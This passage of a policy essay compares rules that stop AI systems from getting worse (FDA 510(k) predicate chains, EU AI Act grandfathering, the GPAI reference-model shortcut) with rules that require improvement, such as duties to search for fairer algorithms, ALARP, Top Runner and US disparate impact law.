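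A device that passes can serve as the predicate for later ones. If a device fails at step 2 or 3, the manufacturer needs another route. De Novo review is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no suitable predicate, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. In both, the FDA judges the evidence about the device itself.

Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route. The FDA updated its public list of AI devices on September 4, 2026, according to its *CDRH New* page. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways* reports that the list had 1,614 entries the next day, of which 1,553 (96.2%) had 510(k) clearance, 40 had gone through De Novo review and 21 had premarket approval. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive. The share seems stable, since AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports the same percentage (1,376 of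 1,430) for devices authorised through 2025.

The FDA's comparison of a new device with an older one, its predicate, protects patients from a device that is less safe or effective than the predicate but does little about the predicate's own faults. When Congress set up the system in 1976, it let manufacturers use devices already on sale as predicates, although the FDA had never reviewed most of them. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that a process based on equivalence could not establish that devices were safe and effective. It recommended replacing the process, but the FDA kept it.

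Suppose a cancer detector finds 92% of cancers in White patients and 80% in Black patients. A new device with the same two figures is equivalent to it, and so is the device after that. Outsiders would have trouble noticing the gap, because manufacturers rarely publish detection rates by race. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examined the public summaries of all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Only 26 reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the test data.

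### Chains of predicates

A device's predicate had its own predicate, so researchers can trace the chain of comparisons back. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced these chains for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021, and found that more than a third originated from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain.

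The pattern had hardly changed by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* identified 141 different predicates for that year's devices, and 50 of them (35%) did not appear on the FDA's AI list. The true share of predicates without AI may be lower, since the list is incomplete. The median age of the predicates was 2.2 years, though the oldest dated from 2006.

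A predicate without AI can be a reasonable comparison. If a technician used to outline a heart chamber by hand in a software program and an algorithm now draws the outline, the FDA can compare the resulting measurements. But the algorithm may fail in ways the older program could not, for example on images from a scanner missing from its training data. Showing equivalence on a typical set of images would not reveal those failures.

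*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) found odder comparisons when it traced the predicates of 98 devices that help radiologists detect, diagnose or prioritise disease. For 73 of these, the chain led back to a device with a matching function. The other 25, which help with diagnosis, all descended from two devices, one for breast lesions and one, OsteoDetect, for bone fractures. OsteoDetect was the predicate for two breast cancer detectors, one of which, Transpara, then became the most common predicate for later breast cancer detectors. A device that detects collapsed lungs also relied on a fracture detector.

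A breast cancer detector cannot meaningfully be "no worse" than a fracture detector, because the two make different mistakes with different consequences. The breast cancer detectors may still be safe. The FDA also sets requirements, called special controls, for each type of moderate-risk device, and a manufacturer has to meet them whichever predicate it names. These can include detailed performance testing, and in such cases they probably protect patients more than the comparison with the predicate does.

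For 56 of the 98 devices, Youssef and colleagues found no public information about how the developer decided which answers were correct. Only 7 had used biopsies. If a device and its predicate were both trained on the same biased clinical measurement, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### How small losses add up

Equivalence allows for some difference between devices, so the last device in a long chain can be much worse than the first. Suppose the first device has a sensitivity of 0.90, meaning it detects 90% of cases, and each new device's sensitivity may be up to 0.02 lower than its comparator's.

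| | Lowest sensitivity allowed if the comparator is the previous device | Cases missed per 1,000 | Lowest sensitivity allowed if the comparator is always the first device | Cases missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First device | 0.90 | 100 | 0.90 | 100 |
| After 1 comparison | 0.88 | 120 | 0.88 | 120 |
| After 3 comparisons | 0.84 | 160 | 0.88 | 120 |
| After 5 comparisons | 0.80 | 200 | 0.88 | 120 |

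If each new device may miss up to a fifth more cases than the previous one, the number of missed cases can double after five comparisons, even though every device passed. Comparing every device with the original one instead would limit the increase to a fifth.

Statisticians who work on drug trials call this drift bio-creep. They study it in non-inferiority trials, which test new treatments the same way Spotify tests its guardrail metrics. A strict test makes the worst case very unlikely. Suppose each study is large enough that a device exactly as good as its comparator passes 90% of the time, while a device that is 0.02 worse passes only 2.5% of the time, the usual limit on false passes. The chance of five such false passes in a row is then about one in 100 million.

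The smaller the loss, the more likely a device is to pass. A device that is 0.01 worse passes about 37% of the time, so if 20 manufacturers each submit such a device, about seven will reach the market. The next manufacturer can choose any of these as its predicate.

In *Bio-creep in Non-inferiority Clinical Trials* (2010), Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated long series of drug trials and found that bio-creep was rare unless the existing treatment had become less effective than in earlier trials. This exception matters for medical AI because hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients over time. If these changes cut a predicate's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.84, a new device with a sensitivity of 0.83 in today's hospitals could pass as equivalent.

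Software updates can cause the same problem much faster. In *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2021), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a regulator that approved a stream of updates automatically. Under simple approval rules, accuracy regularly declined gradually. Rules that limited the rate of bad approvals over the whole series controlled the decline and still let most good updates through.

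A chain of comparisons could permit the fall from 0.90 to 0.80, but the fall is not a forecast, because the 510(k) process has no single numerical margin and competition gives developers a reason to improve their products. Nobody can check the public record for drift, because only 49 of the 168 summaries from 2024 reported both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people whom a device correctly clears). A regulator could prevent most drift by requiring each device to stay within the margin of both its immediate predicate and the first device in the chain.

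### Systems already in use under the EU AI Act

A law can also protect the status quo by applying new requirements only to new systems. The EU AI Act classifies AI for hiring, credit scoring and other uses as high-risk, and requires providers of such systems to examine their training data for bias, among other duties. Under Article 111, these duties apply to a system already on the market or in use on the cut-off date only if its design later undergoes "significant changes".

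The cut-off was originally August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed it along with the duties themselves:

| Type of system | Exempt if on the market or in use before | Must comply even if unchanged by |
|---|---|---|
| Private hiring, credit and other listed high-risk uses | December 2, 2027 | No deadline |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 | No deadline |
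| High-risk AI intended for public authorities | The same two dates, depending on type | August 2, 2030 |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |

The Act's outright bans, such as the one on certain kinds of manipulative AI, also apply to old systems. Other EU law does too, so a job applicant can still bring a discrimination claim over an exempt hiring tool. But the applicant would have to find evidence of bias that the Act would otherwise have required the provider to look for.

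The exemption also covers new copies of a system, not just those already in use. According to the lawmakers' explanation in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the date of the first sale determines whether each "type and model" of system is exempt. A company that sells its hiring software to one employer in November 2027 could sell the same version to hundreds more in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the law. Postponing the cut-off therefore gives companies 16 more months to bring exempt hiring and credit systems to market, and two more years for AI in regulated products.

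How long the exemption lasts will depend on what "significant changes" means. A recital to the original Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, treats the phrase as equivalent to "substantial modification". The Act defines that term partly by what the provider planned for in its first conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the requirements. Exempt systems never had this assessment, so the definition fits them badly. Cobalt, another law firm, notes in *Digital omnibus on AI* that the amending law doesn't clarify the term, which leaves companies uncertain.

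This uncertainty could discourage repairs. Suppose a vendor could reduce the racial disparity in its hiring tool by retraining it for €20,000, and full compliance with the Act would cost €300,000. If retraining counts as a significant change, the repair will cost €320,000 in total, while leaving the disparity alone will cost nothing. A final deadline would mostly remove this incentive, because a vendor that had to comply by 2030 anyway would save little by putting off the repair. This is a good argument for giving private systems a deadline like the one for public authorities.

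### What exempt power plants did

American air-pollution law has offered a similar exemption for decades. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments set strict standards for new power plants and factories. Existing plants faced weaker rules unless their owners made major modifications. An owner could therefore avoid expensive pollution controls by keeping an old plant running.

In *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue studied 44 electric utilities between 1969 and 1983. They found that the stricter rules for new plants raised the average age of the plants in use, but found no statistically significant effect on emissions from this aging.

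The modification trigger seems to have affected investment too. In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012), Bushnell and Wolfram studied coal plants after the government began to enforce the trigger more strictly. They found some evidence that owners spent less on improving the plants most at risk of losing their exemption, but again no discernible effect on emissions.

There is reasonable evidence that exemptions keep old equipment in use and discourage owners from upgrading it, but these two studies don't show that the delay made the air dirtier. For AI, this supports the worry that vendors will leave exempt systems unchanged, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm would follow.

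A coal plant can run for 50 years, but lenders have to retrain a credit model once its accuracy has drifted too far. If retraining counts as a significant change, most exemptions may end within a few years even without a deadline. If it doesn't, a vendor could keep updating a system indefinitely without ever having to examine it for bias under the Act. A broader definition of significant change would end exemptions sooner but discourage useful repairs.

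### At least as good, on railways and roads

French railway engineers use a safety principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as requiring a new transport system to have an overall level of risk at least as good as that of "any equivalent existing system".

The word "any" in GAMAB can be read in two ways. If it means every equivalent system, a new railway must be at least as safe as the safest one in operation, and the standard rises whenever somebody builds a safer one. If it means whichever equivalent system the builder chooses, GAMAB works more like 510(k) clearance, where a manufacturer can choose a weak predicate for comparison.

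"Globally" means that the comparison covers total risk, so engineers can accept more of one danger in return for less of another. Suppose an old line has 10 deaths per billion journeys, 6 among passengers and 4 among people at level crossings. A new line with 2 passenger deaths and 7 at crossings passes with a total of 9, although its crossings are more dangerous. A new line with the same 10 deaths as the old one would also pass, even if cheap barriers could have prevented some of them. It would fail under a rule that required reducing risk wherever practicable.

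For driverless cars, the existing system is human driving, and regulators have to decide which human drivers to compare the cars with. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. About 30% of US road deaths involve a drunk driver. Leaving those deaths out lowers the rate to roughly 0.76, if we ignore the small share of miles that people drive drunk. A driverless car with a rate of 0.9 would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the average sober one.

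Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains a demanding version of such a rule. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to make roads safer. The cars are still compared with existing human driving, but at a standard that many drivers fail to meet. Regulators could do the same for other AI systems, for example by comparing a hiring tool with an employer's fairest recruiters instead of its average ones.

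Even so, a comparison with human drivers leaves out harms that come from the roads themselves. If most pedestrian deaths in a city happen on a few fast, badly lit streets, a driverless car could meet the standard by matching a careful human on those streets and still kill about as many people there.

### The reference model in the EU code of practice

The EU has a similar comparison for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to assessing systemic risks, including loss of human control over a model and help with biological or cyber attacks. They can skip some of this work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

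A model qualifies if it meets three conditions for the risk in question:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

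The company also has to leave a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty. If the model qualifies, the company doesn't need independent outside experts to evaluate it for that risk.

Unlike most non-regression rules, the benchmark condition counts a higher score against the new model. A model that is better at planning cyberattacks is more dangerous, so the new model has to be no more capable than the model it is compared with. The shortcut is therefore useful mainly for smaller or cheaper models, and a company releasing its most powerful model yet will rarely be able to use it.

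The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also guards against the weaknesses of predicate chains better than 510(k) does. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. Apparently, then, a model that skipped parts of the assessment should not be able to serve as the reference for the next one. The text doesn't make this explicit, but if regulators read it this way, small increases in risk cannot build up from model to model.

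The reference can also lose its status. If a company discovers that its reference model is not safe, it has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. In the 510(k) system, by contrast, later devices keep their clearance when a predicate turns out to have a serious fault, unless the FDA acts against them separately.

The main weakness is the treatment of models from before July 2025. A company can use one as a reference without completing the full assessment if it knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think the risks are unacceptable. An old model can therefore qualify partly because nobody has found a problem with it. The danger is limited because these models are much less capable than today's best, but people can now connect them to new tools. A company would have to consider such changes under the first and third conditions, because the benchmark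 scores might not reveal them.

The comparison also covers changes in risk, not its present level. The Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, but a new model with the same bias as its reference model would not fail the comparison because of that bias.

### The case for these rules

Preventing backsliding is valuable even when the baseline is poor. If 510(k) clearance were not required, a manufacturer could replace a detector that misses 10% of cancers with a cheaper one that misses 20%, and hospitals might take years to notice. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* found only a few recalls that might have affected a device's AI. This is mildly reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because a radiologist who misses a tumour may never find out that the software missed it too.

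A comparison can also take much less work than a full assessment. A regulator can compare how two devices read the same 1,000 scans without deciding how many missed cancers would be acceptable. For large AI models, the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most full evaluations of a single risk, while a company can run a set of lightweight benchmarks much faster.

The amount of testing needed depends on how common the harm is. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Less serious crashes happen more often and provide evidence sooner, but a self-driving car could have fewer minor crashes than human drivers and still have more fatal ones.

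Exempting existing systems spares their users disruption. A small hospital may depend on software whose supplier has no staff to prepare the documents that a new law requires, and switching it off could harm patients. The EU also had reason to delay because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. These are good reasons for a transition period of several years but much weaker reasons for a permanent exemption, since suppliers and users can plan for a known deadline.

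The argument from speed is stronger. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that in 2024 the median review took 151 days for AI devices with 510(k) clearance and 372 days for those that went through De Novo review. Part of the gap exists because De Novo devices are more novel and need closer scrutiny. But if a new version of a stroke detector finds 20 more strokes a month than the old one, seven extra months of review would mean about 140 missed strokes.

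Kalra and Groves make a similar case for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of the futures they simulated, allowing the cars onto the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The result depends partly on the cars continuing to improve after release, so a regulator that accepts a small initial gain needs a way to ensure that further gains follow.

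Quick approval matters for repairs as well. The FDA can approve planned updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which would let a manufacturer correct a disparity without a new review if the plan covered that kind of change. Only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan. Manufacturers of the other devices would need a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so they have some of the same incentive to leave a known flaw alone that a vendor of an exempt system has in Europe.

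## Rules that require improvement, and how they compare

A vendor can sell an exempt hiring tool in Europe for years without looking for a fairer one, because the exemption doesn't oblige it to look. An improvement mandate creates that obligation. A few mandates set a level that every company must reach by a certain date, but most require only a search or reasonable effort, not a particular result. The main American version, disparate impact law, lost most of its federal backing in 2025 and 2026.

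### A duty to search for a fairer model

In a disparate impact claim, the rejected applicant normally has to find the less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes little sense for algorithms. The applicant has no access to the company's data or training code, while the company's developers already train and compare many models to find an accurate one. Comparing them on disparity too would add little work.

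The proposal changes the second step of the claim. A company could defend its model as necessary only if it had reasonably searched for a fairer one before deployment. The plaintiff could still win at the third step by finding an alternative the company had missed.

The proposal has some legal history. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, decided soon after the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact claims in 1971, a federal appeals court made employers show that no acceptable alternative would serve as well with less racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court described finding an alternative as something the plaintiff could do. Congress wrote the concept of an alternative into the statute in 1991 by referring to the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", without settling what that law had been. Given this history, a court could adopt the duty to search, or it could follow the usual reading and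 leave the burden on the plaintiff.

Under the duty, a company would need four procedures:

1. It collects or estimates applicants' race, sex and other protected characteristics, and protects that data.
2. It measures disparities before deployment and regularly afterwards.
3. It searches for fairer models and records why it stopped.
4. It decides when to adopt a fairer model and puts it into use.

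Black and colleagues would expect a company to take any step that pays for itself, such as collecting data that improves accuracy enough to cover the cost. They would also expect it to use methods that independent research has shown to work, and to spend more where the disparity is larger. Money already spent on the current model would not count as a reason to keep it. Some useful steps need no new data. For example, researchers working with US tax records reduced disparities by training a model to predict how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether the taxpayer had committed fraud.

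In its strictest form, the duty covers only alternatives that are as accurate as the current model, so it includes a non-regression rule. Black and colleagues use that definition to show that fairer models exist even under the strictest reading of the law, but they don't recommend it as the general standard. They also warn that accuracy is an unreliable measure when the labels are wrong. For example, a hospital could retrain its spending algorithm many times without finding a version that predicts illness, unless it changed what the algorithm predicts.

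### When a company can stop searching

Lenders have complained that the search for a less discriminatory model has no natural end. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) provides a stopping rule for one part of that search, in which the lender retrains a model with different random choices and keeps the version with the smallest gap between groups.

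The expected gain from training one more model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The company knows neither number, but it can put a ceiling on both. After t models, the ceiling on the chance is

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

where α is the accepted risk that the ceiling is wrong at any point in the search, for example 0.05. The improvement cannot be larger than the gap that remains. The company stops when the product of the two ceilings falls below a threshold it has chosen.

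Suppose the fairest model so far has a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, and no later model improves on it.

| Models trained | Highest plausible chance that the next one is fairer | Ceiling on the expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.74 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.10 points |

A company that ignores expected gains below 0.1 points could stop after about 985 models. If it can justify assuming that very fair models are no more common than slightly less fair ones, the upper limit on the improvement halves and it could stop after about 450.

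Hays and colleagues tested the rule on public data about incomes, employment and mortgages. The gap often varied by about 20 points among retrained models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, another one added only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than 10. Under the rule, retraining usually continued for tens of models longer than necessary, and longer still on the mortgage data.

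These tests involved training about 4 million models, at an estimated cost of $165. But each model learned from at most 3,000 records, and a real lender may have millions. More data makes each model more expensive to train and probably leaves less variation to exploit. The results are therefore good evidence that a basic search can be cheap, but weak evidence of how much it would achieve at a bank.

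The rule also becomes too demanding when training is expensive. If the 0.1-point threshold reflected the true cost of training one model, training 985 would cost as much as the company would pay to remove a 98-point gap, nearly ten times its actual gap. A court could reasonably accept the calculation as proof that a company had retrained enough, but it shouldn't require every company to retrain that much.

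The calculation also applies only to the training procedure the company chose. A lender could show that retraining with its current variables is pointless and never try different ones. Hays and colleagues present their method as one part of a larger search. They also suggest that a regulator could run it in reverse, using a company's decision to stop to estimate how little the company valued a smaller gap.

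### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has required improvement for much longer. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes employers protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers describe the goal as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had already interpreted "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

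Suppose barriers at a level crossing would cost £3 million and prevent one death, a benefit the authorities value at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the barriers. But if the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the railway has to install them, even if the line is already as safe as every other line. The duty applies to old lines as well as new ones.

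Under ALARP, the bank from the lending example would have to adopt Candidate 1, which would give 100 more loans to group B, unless it could prove that losing 0.5% of profit was grossly disproportionate to that benefit. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the harm, but somebody still has to decide how much each harm matters. Safety regulators have decades of practice in valuing a prevented death, while there is no agreed value for a wrongly refused loan. It is also hard to account for the 20 people from group A who would lose their loans.

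### Following the best product on the market

Japan's Top Runner programme, introduced in the late 1990s to save energy, avoids some of these valuations. Officials find the most efficient product on sale in a category, such as refrigerators, and allow for expected technical progress to set a target that all manufacturers must reach several years later. Each manufacturer must meet the target on average across the products it ships, so it can still sell some inefficient models if others make up for them.

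A regulator could do something similar for hiring software. Suppose five tools with similar accuracy have adverse impact ratios of 0.65, 0.70, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.86. A non-regression rule would let all five stay where they are. A Top Runner rule would give the four vendors below 0.86 until, say, 2030 to reach it. They could hardly claim this was impossible, because a competitor would already be selling such a tool.

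However, a laboratory can test every refrigerator under the same conditions, whereas a hiring tool's ratio depends partly on who applies. The vendor with the best ratio may simply have customers with unusual applicants, so the regulator would have to run all five tools on the same applications. Vendors might also delay releasing a fairer tool to keep the next target low. And if every vendor trains on recruiters' past decisions, the best tool on the market may still be poor.

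### Reasonable efforts in hospitals and on platforms

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. A 2024 rule under that section gives hospitals and other covered organisations two continuing duties, which apply from May 2025. They must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each of those tools.

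These duties apply to tools a hospital already uses, so the old kidney equation would have come up for review no matter how long the laboratory had used it. The rule does not ban race as an input, and a hospital could keep race in a calculator if it had good evidence that removing it would harm patients. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources and on what the developer has disclosed.

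The list of inputs is the weak point. A tool that predicts spending from past medical bills alone uses none of the listed inputs, so the hospital would have no specific duty to find it, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. Searching for differences in results would catch more biased tools than searching for listed inputs.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers a broader set of harms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess at least once a year how their services and algorithms contribute to risks such as illegal content, damage to elections and harm to children. They must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce those risks, which can include changing the recommender system. Independent auditors check their compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

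The time-spent guardrail alone would be a poor defence under the Act for the video platform that rejected a less harmful ranker, because the platform has to explain why its measures are adequate for the risk. But the Act sets no numerical limit on harm. A platform can describe dozens of measures without showing that users see fewer harmful videos, and an auditor may struggle to prove that it should have done more.

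### The reversal in the United States

American policy has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, 2025). The order required all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules and to review pending cases and existing court settlements.

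The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) followed a year later with *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which removed the "effects test", the credit regulation's name for disparate impact, and stated that the underlying law does not recognise it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with it.

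Employment came next. The Office of Legal Counsel advises the rest of the federal government on what the law means. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had been reading the statute unconstitutionally. The opinion keeps the three steps of a claim but makes each one harder for the plaintiff:

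- The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- Aptitude tests and other selection procedures are "presumptively job-related". Only an arbitrary practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.
- The plaintiff must prove that an alternative is equally effective, taking its cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer can keep the existing practice.

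If the bank's model were a hiring test, candidate 1 would fail at the last step because of the half percent of profit. The bank would also probably never have to defend its current model with evidence, since a score meant to predict performance has a plausible link to the job. This favors the current model more than a non-regression rule with no margin does, because the current model also stays in place when nobody can tell which practice is better.

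The opinion also describes the validation requirements in the Uniform Guidelines (the EEOC's rules on selection tests) as unlawful. The Guidelines list up to 34 "essential" items of documentation for a single validation study, in addition to the search for alternatives. According to the opinion, the Guidelines were "still in effect" when it came out, but the White House review of their proposed rescission could change that.

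### Does a search for fairness discriminate?

The government's main argument is that disparate impact rules push employers to make decisions based on race. The Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on *Ricci*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The city feared a disparate impact claim if it used the results, and candidates who had earned promotion did not receive it. The office maintains that even a neutral practice is intentional discrimination if an employer adopts it to change the racial balance.

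If that is right, a duty to search for fairer algorithms would be hard to defend, because its purpose is to choose a model with a smaller disparity. Black and colleagues reply that comparing models is different from considering an applicant's race. The developer looks at results for whole groups, and the chosen model then applies the same rule to every applicant. They also point out that the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions concerned decisions about individuals, under a part of the Constitution that doesn't apply directly to private companies.

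Their reply works best for a search before deployment, when nobody has yet earned a promotion or received a loan. *Ricci* itself allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. The reply is weaker for candidate 1, where the bank would take 20 approvals from group A to improve the ratio, than for a model that approves more creditworthy people from B and refuses nobody from A who would have repaid.

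The CFPB's argument is mostly about wording. The employment and housing laws include phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect", but the credit law has none. The regulation had relied on congressional reports from the 1970s instead. The CFPB also worried that lenders would consider race to avoid liability, or would avoid innovative methods because they couldn't predict the effect on each group.

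The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the change. Opponents cited a federal appeals court ruling that disparate impact claims are valid under the credit law. They added that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision, and that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders using race to avoid liability. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer law group NCLC, points to 50 years of consistent practice by Congress, courts and regulators. In *Trump's Executive Order*, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, accuses the president of misunderstanding the law.

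The textual argument is serious, and only the courts can settle it. The practical argument has less evidence to support it. *Ricci* shows that fear of a lawsuit can lead an employer to treat people unfairly, but one case doesn't show how often this happens, or that it happens when developers compare models.

### What remains of disparate impact law

The Justice Department's opinion doesn't change the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that workers can still bring private and state-law claims. The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination, which matters for hiring software because in 2025 a federal judge let applicants aged 40 and over jointly pursue a claim that Workday's screening tools had disadvantaged them.

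The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, but applicants for most personal loans now have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its underwriting model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. Executive Order 14281 also told the U.S. attorney general to look for ways to challenge such state laws, so some may not survive.

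Companies therefore face conflicting risks. An employer that measures disparities and changes its model could face a claim of intentional discrimination, while one that doesn't measure them could lose a private lawsuit or breach state law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) says this complicates the decision whether to keep testing. Banks may change less. One comment on the credit rule predicted little effect on their compliance departments, because states and private plaintiffs can still sue.

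### Five updates or two

An improvement mandate can achieve less than it promises if it makes updates expensive. Suppose the bank starts with an adverse impact ratio of 0.67, and each update has to close a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.90. After n updates the ratio is

0.90 − 0.23 × 0.8ⁿ

Five updates bring the ratio to 0.82. If compliance costs limit the bank to two updates in the same period, the ratio reaches 0.75. A non-regression rule guarantees only 0.67.

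On these figures, the mandate gives a better result even when it slows the bank down. But 0.67 is the worst result the non-regression rule allows, and the bank may do better voluntarily. Five voluntary updates that each closed about 8.5% of the distance would also bring the ratio to 0.75. The interviews with lenders give little reason to expect this, since some firms would not accept any loss of accuracy to reduce the disparity.

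Updates also bring ordinary improvements, which the ratio does not measure. Suppose each update lets the bank approve 15 more creditworthy people per 1,000 applicants in each group, whichever rule applies. The bank starts with 600 approvals in group A and 400 in group B. Under the mandate, it then approves enough extra people from B to reach the required ratio.

| | Updates | Approved per 1,000 in A | Approved per 1,000 in B | Ratio |
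|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-regression rule | 5 | 675 | 475 | 0.70 |
| Mandate with cheap compliance | 5 | 675 | 557 | 0.82 |
| Mandate with costly compliance | 2 | 630 | 474 | 0.75 |

When compliance slows the bank down, the mandate produces a better ratio than the non-regression rule, but group B gets no more loans and group A gets 45 fewer. This result depends on the assumed 15 approvals per update. If updates bring smaller general improvements, the mandate is better for group B even when it slows the bank down.

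Much of this delay arises because the duty applies only when the bank updates its model. If the bank had to close a fifth of the distance every year whether or not it changed its model, it could no longer avoid the requirement by skipping an update.

### How a company can meet a target without helping anyone

A ratio compares two groups, so a bank can improve it by treating the better-off group worse. If the bank keeps 400 approvals in group B and cuts group A from 600 to 485, the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82. Cutting A to 470 and B to 388 would produce about the same ratio but leave both groups worse off. Adding a floor on each group's approvals prevents this, but a strict floor would also block candidate 1. Letting group A's approvals fall slightly below its floor would allow the bank to narrow the gap without making large cuts.

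The bank could also change who applies. Suppose it discourages 111 people from group B whom it would have refused anyway. It now approves 400 of 889 applicants, or 45%, and the ratio rises to 0.75, as much progress as two genuine updates, with no extra loans. The same CFPB rule that removed the effects test also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to statements that show an intention to discriminate. An auditor would therefore need to watch the number of applications as well as the approval rates. The auditor would also need to watch interest rates, since the bank could approve more people from group B on terms they can't afford.

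At a small company, such as a bank with 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone typically moves the measured ratio by about 0.04 from one year to the next. The mandate's first required step, from 0.67 to 0.72, is only slightly larger, so the bank could fail despite a real improvement or pass without changing anything.

A duty to search is less vulnerable to this, because the bank complies by searching properly, whatever the year's figures are. But a bank can search without ever intending to act on the results. Black and colleagues would count a company's rejection of a fairer model as evidence against the company, even though this risks punishing lenders for searching.

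### A dated floor with scheduled reviews

The two kinds of rule can work together if each is used for what it does well. The bank could first record its approvals, prices, wrongful refusals and adverse impact ratio on a fixed date, such as January 1, 2027. Until the first review, it would compare every update with that record instead of the previous model. This would prevent small losses from building up, and an urgent repair would have to pass only this one comparison.

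Every two years, even if it had changed nothing, the bank would have to treat its current model as if it were a new proposal. An independent auditor would measure the model's disparities, and the bank would search for alternatives using an agreed method. If it found a fairer model within an agreed limit on lost profit, it would adopt that model or publish its reasons for refusing.

Suppose the limit on lost profit is 1%, neither group's approvals may fall by more than 5%, and the ratio may not fall at all. Candidate 1 now passes because it reduces profit by only 0.5% and group A's approvals by 3.3%. Candidate 2 fails because it lowers the ratio. This reverses the bank's decision under the profit floor.

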